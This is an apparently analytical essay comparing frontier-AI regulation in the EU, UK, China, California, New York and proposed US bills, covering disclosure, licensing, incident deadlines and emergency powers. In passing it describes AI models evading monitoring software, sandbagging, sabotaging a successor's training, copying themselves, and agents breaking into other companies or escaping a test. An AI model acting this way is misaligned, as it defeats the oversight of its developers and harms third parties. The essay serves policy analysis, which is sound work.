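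The EU could settle when its duties begin without waiting for a court. Küsters suggests that the Commission use the Code of Practice or guidance on Article 55 to clarify how companies should report serious incidents in testing. That would be quick, but guidance can't override the exemption in Article 2(8), and a company that wanted to resist would cite it. An amendment would be safer. It could make any company that sells a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the Union responsible for the stronger models it keeps in-house, wherever it keeps them. The duty would still depend on access to the European market, as in product law, but a company could no longer postpone it by holding back a particular model. The amendment wouldn't cover a laboratory that sold nothing in Europe, which only the state or country where it works could regulate.

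## What developers must disclose, prove or seek permission for

A law that covers the right model from the first day of training can still do little good if it only requires the developer to publish a web page. In the UK, a developer can refuse to show the government its model. In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that sells its most capable models in the EU must also assess and reduce their risks, and a Chinese company needs official clearance before it opens an influential chatbot to the public. The bills that members of Congress wrote in late 2026 would add licenses, government evaluators inside companies and a ban on superintelligence.

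The strictness of a government's rules is a poor guide to how seriously it takes advanced AI. The British government requires the least of developers, although the prime minister talked in 2023 about losing control of a superintelligence. China has the strictest procedure in force, but most of it concerns what chatbots write about politics and society.

### Testing by consent

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and studies how people could lose control of AI. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, delay a release or make a company fix the problems the institute finds. It relies on promises, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI and found that these commitments and a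 proposal by Anthropic had the lightest requirements.

The American federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also depends on agreements with developers. By June 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Voluntary testing suits a government that thinks the danger may be real but doesn't yet know enough to write rules. It can work well while both sides gain from it. Developers get free tests from specialists who can draw on the state's knowledge of weapons and hacking, and officials learn about some models before the public does.

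This is a worse bargain for the companies in the developers' scenario. If AI does most of the research, a developer loses more progress for each week it waits for testers. Access also becomes more sensitive, as Anthropic showed when it redacted much of METR's evidence because the material could help competitors. And a developer has most reason to refuse a test when it expects to fail. If AI instead proves ordinary, the UK will have spent little beyond the salaries of some testers, whose skills it would also need under any stricter law.

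### Publishing a safety framework

California's SB 53 turns part of that voluntary practice into law. A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, among them:

- the capabilities at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company tests for them;
- the safeguards it applies when a model has such capabilities;
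- how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- its use of outside assessors;
- its protection of unreleased weights;
- the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, requires much the same. LawAI, a legal research institute, accurately calls such duties "transparency" requirements, because they let the state see what a company has decided to do but leave the decision to the company.

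California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The evasion clause suits the developers' scenario, but the single-incident limit does not, because agents could plant small flaws in thousands of systems over a year without any one flaw doing $1 billion of damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, left out the single-incident requirement.

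The law's main weakness is that a company can comply by following a weak framework. Suppose two companies each find that a new model can switch off the software that monitors it. In its framework, Company A promised to take such a model out of internal use until engineers had solved the problem. Company B promised only that a committee would review the matter. Both companies keep using the model for research, B after a one-hour committee meeting. Company A has broken the law, and California's attorney general can sue it, but Company B has complied.

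A developer therefore breaks the law if it violates its own framework, but usually not if it writes a weak one. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend vague wording, since the company might break any firm commitment it makes. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. It can't leave out a required subject or make materially false statements about its risks. Someone harmed by Company B's model could also sue for negligence and offer the weak framework as evidence. But the lawsuit would come after the harm, and in the developers' scenario the point is to prevent it.

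California had considered a stronger duty. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have required reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits, and prohibited companies from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Company B could not have defended itself under that law by pointing to its committee meeting. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but he wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", so disbelief in the danger doesn't explain the weaker law, at least in his case. New York's legislature also passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the later amendment dropped it.

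Requirements for outside audits had a similar history. According to CSIS, California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York removed one after fierce opposition. Both states ask developers only to disclose whether they used outside assessors. Illinois requires outside assessment. An audit helps with weak frameworks only if the auditor is allowed to judge the framework itself, because an auditor who only checked compliance would find Company B fully compliant.

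In September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Senate leaders to have the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. The same month, ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that Newsom had ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

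Disclosure does some good even in the developers' scenario. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and a published framework gives them a standard to compare with what they see at work. A company that values its reputation may also hesitate to publish a framework much weaker than its competitors'. But both effects depend on people noticing. When agents do most of the research, fewer employees see the work, and those who do may not understand all of it. A California office also receives summaries of internal risk assessments, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt a model.

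If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, this kind of law adds very little burden, because the leading developers had already written safety frameworks voluntarily. That light burden is a large part of why it passed.

### Showing that a risk is acceptable

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intrusion. Most of the practical detail is in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice.

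A company that has signed the Code might be developing a model that can run most of the experiments needed to train its successor. It would first write a framework, as it would in California, and give it to the AI Office. The framework defines tiers for each type of risk, mostly by capability, and at least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The company must also estimate when it will first have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The Act's Code thus has developers give a regulator written forecasts, whatever the Act's drafters expected of AI in 2021.

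Next the company identifies the model's systemic risks. It must consider risks to public health, fundamental rights and society broadly, but the Code names four that it must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code's list of possible causes of loss of control includes deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and the autonomous improvement of AI. The last of these would be an immediate concern with the imaginary model.

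The company then works out how the harm could happen. For example, the model might tamper with its successor's training so that the successor keeps a goal nobody chose. The company tests whether the model has the ability and the inclination to do this, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its tests must bring out the model's full abilities and account for possible sandbagging, where a model performs badly on purpose. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too, but the Code excuses a company that can't find any or whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

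Under the Code, the company must then judge whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it is. SB 53 leaves this decision entirely to the company's own framework. If the risk is not acceptable, the Code requires the company to add safeguards or hold the model back. The safeguards it suggests range from filtering training data and releasing a model in stages to less mature techniques, such as making a model's reasoning visible or stopping it from undermining other safeguards. Finally, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

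Company B would have more trouble in Europe. The Commission can find that a one-hour committee meeting doesn't satisfy Article 55, whatever the company's framework promised. It can evaluate the model, require safeguards where it has serious and substantiated concerns, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A company that hasn't signed the Code must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

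But the company still decides which risks are acceptable, and officials have no agreed measurement with which to contradict it. Requiring state-of-the-art tests can't make up for weaknesses in the best tests available, and METR's evaluators already find it hard to measure the abilities that matter for AI research. Two honest experts might examine the imaginary model and disagree completely about whether it would sabotage its successor.

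The Act is a product law, but the Code written under it has a chapter on loss of control, partly because legislators left the details to independent experts. Recital 110 of the Act, which explains what systemic risks may include, already mentioned models that copy themselves or train other models. Yoshua Bengio, who takes loss of control very seriously, was a chair of one of the groups that wrote the Code. The Act's general duty to manage risk allowed the experts to include loss of control. If the Act had instead contained a fixed list of harms drawn up in 2021, they would probably have been limited to bias and faulty products.

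These duties are the most useful now in force for the developers' scenario if they cover models used in-house, which is disputed. They make the developer ask the right questions and give a regulator grounds to reject the answers. Compliance would be expensive for a small firm, but few small firms train such models, and a company can justify lighter measures for a model that turns out to be less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor would still object to making model developers responsible for risks that depend on what customers do. Their objection applies better to manipulation, which happens through the products that customers build, than to a model that trains its own successor.

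### Clearance before launch in China

In China, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, clears such chatbots before the public can use them.

A technical standard published in February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights, and inaccurate answers in specialist services. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5%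 of a set it should answer. The latter set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid those topics.

A model could score perfectly on all this and still be able to break out of a test environment. The labelling rules are not aimed at the developers' concerns either, since they exist to stop people from mistaking synthetic text, pictures and video for real ones. The hidden marks might help an investigator trace what a swarm of agents had published, unless the agents removed the marks.

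China has addressed loss of control only in guidance. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and recommended ways for people to intervene and cut a system off. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added AI to that statute for the first time. It commits the state to monitor AI risks better and supervise safety more strongly, but doesn't give developers any particular test to pass. Draft rules from December 2025 on humanlike chatbots were more specific, but dealt with matters such as emotional dependence.

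Chinese officials could nevertheless use the procedure for something it wasn't designed for, by adding tests for hacking or sabotage to the 2,000 questions about content. Their staff already examine models routinely before launch, and they can change a technical standard more easily than a statute. A new European or American licensing agency would need years to develop the same routine. The assessment would still miss models that developers never offer to the public, and the officials who run it specialize in content rather than AI research.

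In a future without transformative AI, this approval system has serious drawbacks. Companies wait for clearance, small services bear much the same burden as large ones, and citizens get chatbots that avoid what the government dislikes. Someone who wants prior approval for dangerous models has no reason to copy that part.

### Licenses and government evaluators in Congress

American officials already control some releases informally. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argues that the Trump administration's unpublished framework is in practice a licensing system, and that outsiders don't know which models it covers. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to put such control into law, but Congress had passed none of them as of early December 2026. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

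| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines models | What the government could stop | Limits on AI research by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New version of a House bill from July, under Democrat Lori Trahan | Private verification organizations | Dangerous models | None |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill from Democrat Adam Schiff, 3 December | Private verification organizations | Any release of an advanced model without approval | None |
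| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, 2 December | Government evaluators inside companies | Release of models that fall short of federal standards or seem unacceptably dangerous | Possible bounds on capability growth; required human oversight |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Proposal from 23 September, then without a bill number | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Advanced development until rules exist; later, deployment without approval | Permanent ban on superintelligence and its "precursors" |

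The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. That version directly addressed the problem of Company B. Licensed private organizations would judge whether a developer's framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk, and a separate auditor would certify that the developer followed it. The Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute, so that the verifiers could raise their expectations as knowledge improved.

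The July bill would also have let the Commerce Secretary order a company to suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. It would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revision does not override stronger state laws. They consider it the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version, has not formally joined the revision.

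Private verifiers can hire specialists at salaries that a government agency can't match. But if developers can choose among several verifiers, a lenient one will attract customers, much as lenient credit rating agencies did before 2008. How well the bill works would depend on whether the Commerce Department revokes the licenses of verifiers that approve weak frameworks. If transformative AI doesn't arrive soon, the bill would impose a moderate burden, roughly an extra annual audit for a few rich companies.

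A bill could also leave the public worse off than no bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. He thought the draft would arguably make it harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than under existing law.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Its sponsor takes near-term transformative AI seriously. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years, that researchers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", and that the country was hurtling towards artificial general intelligence. Yet his bill relies on a license to release, the traditional tool for drugs and airplanes, which could backfire in the developers'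 scenario. A company denied approval couldn't sell the model but could still use it to develop the next one. Refusal would protect the public from the model but give its developer a reason to use it more in-house. Schiff's essay also recommended independent monitors within AI companies, which would address that danger better than the license.

If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, licensing would cause the harms Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Every advanced model would need approval, which would delay useful ones, and established companies would learn to handle the process better than newcomers.

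### Limits on growth, and liability

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to the developers' scenario. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal and external use, and models would have to meet government standards. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. The draft would let CAISI make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

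A limit on inputs is easier to check than one on capabilities, but it becomes less effective when AI does AI research. A company's training capacity depends roughly on its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then freezing computing power still lets training capacity grow sixfold a year. To hold that growth to threefold, the regulator would have to halve the company's computing power every year. At the 36-fold rate that automated research might bring, the regulator would have to cut it to a twelfth every year. No agency is likely to do that, so a serious limit on inputs would also have to cover the work of the AI agents that find the efficiency gains.

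A limit on capabilities avoids this problem because it applies to the result. But a company learns what a model can do only by training and testing it, so it may build a forbidden model before it knows that it has broken the limit. The company would also have a reason to make its models look weak. Kaplan gave the same warning about limits on pretraining loss. Evaluators who are on site during training are more likely to spot either problem than officials who read a report afterwards.

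Human oversight is also easier to require than to define. Suppose agents propose 400 changes to a training system each day, and one engineer must approve them all. In an eight-hour day, the engineer has 72 seconds for each. The company could still truthfully say that a person had approved every change. To make the review meaningful, CAISI would have to limit the number and size of the changes, or specify how much evidence the reviewer must see.

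The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would have a claim against OpenAI for the July break-in without proving that anybody at OpenAI intended it. This part of the draft depends least on a forecast, because companies' payments would stay low if agents rarely attacked anyone and rise quickly if attacks were common. For harms too large for a company to pay for, the draft has to rely on its powers to intervene beforehand.

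Not all of the draft's sponsors talk as if they expect superintelligence. Celeste Maloy, the Republican, wants developers to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, as quoted in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs argues that no industry gets to police itself. A legislator might give the same reasons for inspecting restaurants. These reasons can still lead to evaluators testing a model before it starts work on its successor, so the bill's supporters don't need to persuade their colleagues to expect superintelligence.

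In a future without transformative AI, the bill's costs would depend on how CAISI used its discretion. CAISI could choose not to impose the growth limits if it saw AI improving slowly, but government evaluators and compulsory standards would cost money from the start. The government would also have staff with access to commercial secrets inside some of the country's most valuable companies, and a president could misuse this arrangement.

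An emergency power to halt a model also requires that the company be able to stop every copy, including agents halfway through a task on rented computers. SB 1047 would have required this shutdown capability, often called a kill switch, but CSIS found that none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York do. Congress would be wise to require it if it wants halt orders to work.

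### A ban on superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. ABC News reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Once the rules were written, companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

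Of the four proposals, this one relies most openly on the developers' forecasts. Sanders argued that it is irresponsible to let industry leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control. Some employees of leading companies agreed. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but preferred a more measured approach.

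A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a model could disempower humanity. The bill therefore also bans "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. These are easier to test for, but they cover too much. Language models can already write a convincing lie, and an agent that edits its own instructions arguably modifies its functions. Read literally, the ban might cover many models already in use, which Casar can't have intended, since he said the bill would not pause all AI. The new department would have to decide how capable of deception a model may be, and the scheme's safety would depend on that decision.

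If the department got the definitions right, the bill would do more than any of the others to stop an American company from automating its way to superintelligence. It would not directly restrict developers abroad, though it directs the government to seek international agreements on a ban. If superintelligence is impossible, or as incoherent an idea as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, banning it would do no harm, since nobody was going to build it. But the pause and the ban on precursors would still hold up the ordinary models that might have produced the medical breakthroughs Casar hopes for.

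## How fast the rules can be applied and changed

A bill in Congress, however strict, protects no one until it passes and its requirements take effect. Officials then need time to learn that something has gone wrong, act on it, and revise the rule when the technology changes. A law on toys or cars can allow years for each step. In the developers' scenario, several generations of models could appear during any one of these steps.

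### A yardstick for the pace of AI

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how much AI can change while a legislature deliberates. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in *Remote Labor Index*. They gave AI agents the instructions and files from projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compared each result with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects in which they judged the agent's work at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5%. Just over a year later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

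The index doesn't show whether AI is speeding up AI research, how dangerous a model is, or how many clients would hire an agent. Its projects are self-contained, so an agent that produces an excellent animation could still choose research questions badly. A legislator who looked instead at the slow gains in reliability that Narayanan's group found would feel much less hurried. But the index does measure paid work, which legislators care about, and it shows that by the time a law takes effect, AI may be able to do many things it couldn't do when the law was drafted.

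### From proposal to duty

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, by which time few people will be using them.

The EU can move faster. It took about eight months to postpone the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before many of the postponed duties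 would have begun.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. Duties on AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

The delay matters less for frontier AI than it may seem. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the omnibus did not change the Act's general application date, and the duties on general-purpose models were already in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, effective 2 December 2026. So the EU can write a new prohibition and bring it into force in about a year when its institutions agree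 on the harm.

China's regulators can issue administrative measures without a vote in the legislature. They published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect four months later. The labelling measures took almost a year. Even a change to a statute can take effect quickly. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in late October 2025, and the amendment applied from 1 January 2026. China could therefore respond to a new danger sooner than the EU, but it has so far used this speed mainly to regulate content and has left loss of control over AI to guidance.

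Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but the UK has not yet passed such a law. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, mentioned the idea but named no bill. During 2025 ministers put off legislating, reportedly to avoid diverging from the Trump administration and later to combine the rules with a wider bill that would also deal with copyright. Parliament's procedures don't explain the delay, since in April 2025 Parliament passed an emergency law in a single day to keep the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running.

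Members of Congress write bills quickly but take a long time to pass them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page Great American AI Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues released on 4 June. Within seven weeks, Obernolte and Trahan produced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as keeping just the fundamental pieces. Neither bill has become law.

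| Measure | First formal step | Duties or powers in force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years and 3 months |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | Proposal, November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| China's generative AI measures | Draft, April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| China's labelling measures | Draft, September 2024 | September 2025 | Almost 12 months |
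| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Draft text, December 2026 | July 2028 for most duties, if Congress passed it in January 2027 | 19 months |
| UK law on frontier models | Manifesto promise, June 2024 | None | 30 months without a law |

The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act draft is longer than the whole rise in Remote Labor Index scores took. Other American drafters chose shorter periods. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarizes a bill that Senator Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program to test the most advanced AI systems, and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for not complying. Ninety days is more realistic for testing than for binding standards,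 because the program could begin with existing tests. According to the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the program's purpose is to give Congress the data it needs to regulate AI later.

Congress could combine the two approaches. A frontier developer already knows which models it is training and which incidents it has had, so it could start reporting both within weeks of enactment. Only the duties that depend on new standards need a long delay.

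### Changing a rule already in force

Legislators who expect a law to become outdated can give another body the power to update it. In the EU, the Commission can change specified parts of the AI Act through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The Commission could change the 10^25 threshold this way, probably within about half a year of finishing the draft and consultation. Narrowing the research exemption in Article 2(8) would require a new law.

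The Code of Practice covers more of the practical detail and is easier to rewrite. Independent experts started work on it in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. A new version wouldn't need a vote in Parliament, but a developer could refuse to sign a stricter one.

California reviews its definitions every year, but the legislature must still pass any change. An ordinary California bill passes by September and takes effect the following January. So if the Department of Technology reports on 1 January 2027 that the compute threshold is too high, the threshold will stay the same until January 2028, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to treat the change as urgent.

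The same calendar applies to California's plans for stricter rules. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies issued their recommendations in two months. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Without an urgency vote, the resulting law would still take effect in 2028.

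The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have given a federal official more freedom, but only to narrow the law's coverage. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce who could raise the thresholds of computing, revenue and spending that determine which developers the law covers, but it mentions no power to lower them. Raising the thresholds could exempt developers of routine models, but it would not extend the law to developers of dangerous models who fall below them.

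A sunset clause makes a provision expire unless legislators renew it, which forces them to reconsider it. The Great American AI Act draft would have put a three-year limit on its ban on state laws about AI development, but three years is a very long time for such a ban. If Congress had passed the draft in January 2027, states could not have filled gaps in the federal rules until January 2030, close to the end of the period in which Anthropic expects powerful AI.

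Developers can update their own safety frameworks faster than any official can. The Great American AI Act draft would have required developers to review these frameworks annually and publish changes within 30 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A company that discovers a new danger can add a safeguard the same month, but it can also remove one just as quickly because a competitor is catching up.

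### How soon officials would hear of an incident

The deadlines for reporting an incident are much shorter, and they differ more than the laws' similar wording would suggest.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
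| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours |

Suppose an agent breaks into another company on a Monday morning and its developer notices immediately. If the rules cover the break-in, the developer would have to tell New York by Thursday and the AI Office by Saturday. It would have 15 days to tell California, unless someone's life was at risk. That is a long time to leave other companies unaware that agents may be attacking them too, though it is a reasonable time to investigate a faulty product.

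Shortening the deadline helps only if the developer notices the incident, because the time runs from when the developer learns of it. Outside researchers reported the attack on RubyGems about four months after OpenAI's agents carried it out. If a developer takes four months to discover an attack, cutting the deadline from 15 days to three means officials hear of it only 12 days sooner at most. Officials would probably learn of incidents sooner if developers had to keep and review logs of what their agents do.

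Officials would also learn more from failed attempts. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the November revision of the FRONTIER Act adds broader incident reporting and penalties for near misses. Aviation regulators have long collected near-miss reports because a near collision reveals much the same fault as a collision. In the developers' scenario, a report that an agent tried and failed to copy itself would be among the most useful an official could get. As with failed tests, though, the penalty should be for concealing a near miss, not for having one.

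### What officials could do next

The AI Office can demand information, evaluate or restrict a model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing a request for information can also lead to a fine. This makes it harder for developers to prolong information gathering, the slowest part of the process. Even so, the inquiries into the July break-in at Hugging Face had not become formal investigations by early December.

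The size of a fine matters as much as its speed. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day. The EU could fine it at most $600 million, about 11 days' revenue. California could fine it at most $1 million per violation, or 26 minutes' revenue. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the caps in state laws at $1 million to $3 million, and the penalty in the Great American AI Act draft at $1 million per violation per day. A daily penalty works better against a company that gains from delay, because the total penalty grows until the violation ends. But at $1 million a day, a single violation would have to last 600 days to reach the EU's maximum for this company.

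A market restriction doesn't stop a developer from using its model internally, and it could backfire in the same way as the MONITOR Act's license. If the Commission withdrew a model from the EU, the developer could give its own researchers the chips that had been serving Europe. The Commission could ask for limits on what a company does in-house as safeguards, and the threat of losing European sales could persuade the company to accept them. But the company could also decide that a few months of faster research were worth more than a few months of European revenue.

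American officials acted much faster in June 2026, when they used export controls against Anthropic's models. The order barred only foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone to avoid risking a violation, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The July FRONTIER Act had the most carefully designed emergency power of the proposals. A licensed private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

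The developer could ask for a rapid hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. The bill would also have made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds, which would have ruled out another improvised use of export controls.

Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. That is less than a fifth of the imaginary developer's daily revenue, so a company that thought it was weeks away from a decisive lead might be tempted to pay. The bill's criminal penalties for willful violations are therefore probably the stronger deterrent.

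The order would also have depended on a finding about a particular model. A developer that had to stop using one model might keep training another, and the Secretary would then need new evidence to restrict that one.

Other proposals differ mainly in who acts first. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action. It would also require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). California's recommendations combine a similar emergency power with a requirement that companies develop shutdown procedures and have them verified. Companies would need to practice such a shutdown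 well before any emergency.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). Anthropic has since promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Going to court first can be quick, since American judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But the government would need to persuade a judge before it had been able to examine the model properly. Even if the judge blocked the release, the developer could still use the model internally.

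None of these proposals specifies what evidence is enough. California refers to an "emergency", and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors refer to a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI objects that these terms require judgment rather than measurement, so an official would have to interpret them under pressure. The FRONTIER Act's "present or impending catastrophic risk" is hardly more precise. An official who has two days to decide whether a model's odd behavior meets such a standard may well wait for more evidence.

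### The case for slowness

Legislatures and agencies are slow partly because they consult people who know more than they do. China's draft rules of April 2023 covered the research and development of generative AI, and would have given companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. After a month of public comments, regulators dropped the three-month limit and confined the rules to services for the public. Developers were right that the deadline was impractical, but the revision also left out models that companies use only in-house. Consultation corrects the errors that commenters care about, and people who might be harmed by an unreleased model had little reason to comment in 2023.

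Slow adoption even improved the AI Act. If the EU had adopted the 2021 proposal within a year, the Act would have preceded ChatGPT and contained no duties for general-purpose models. But the Act also set some deadlines too early. The EU postponed the high-risk duties largely because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds a similar problem in the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, where key duties depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. If a law requires such evaluations before the methods exist, companies will produce paperwork instead of test results.

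Courts and hearings also protect companies from officials who would halt models to punish their critics. A mistaken order would do damage even if officials issued it in good faith, because hospitals and banks increasingly depend on these models and could lose access without warning.

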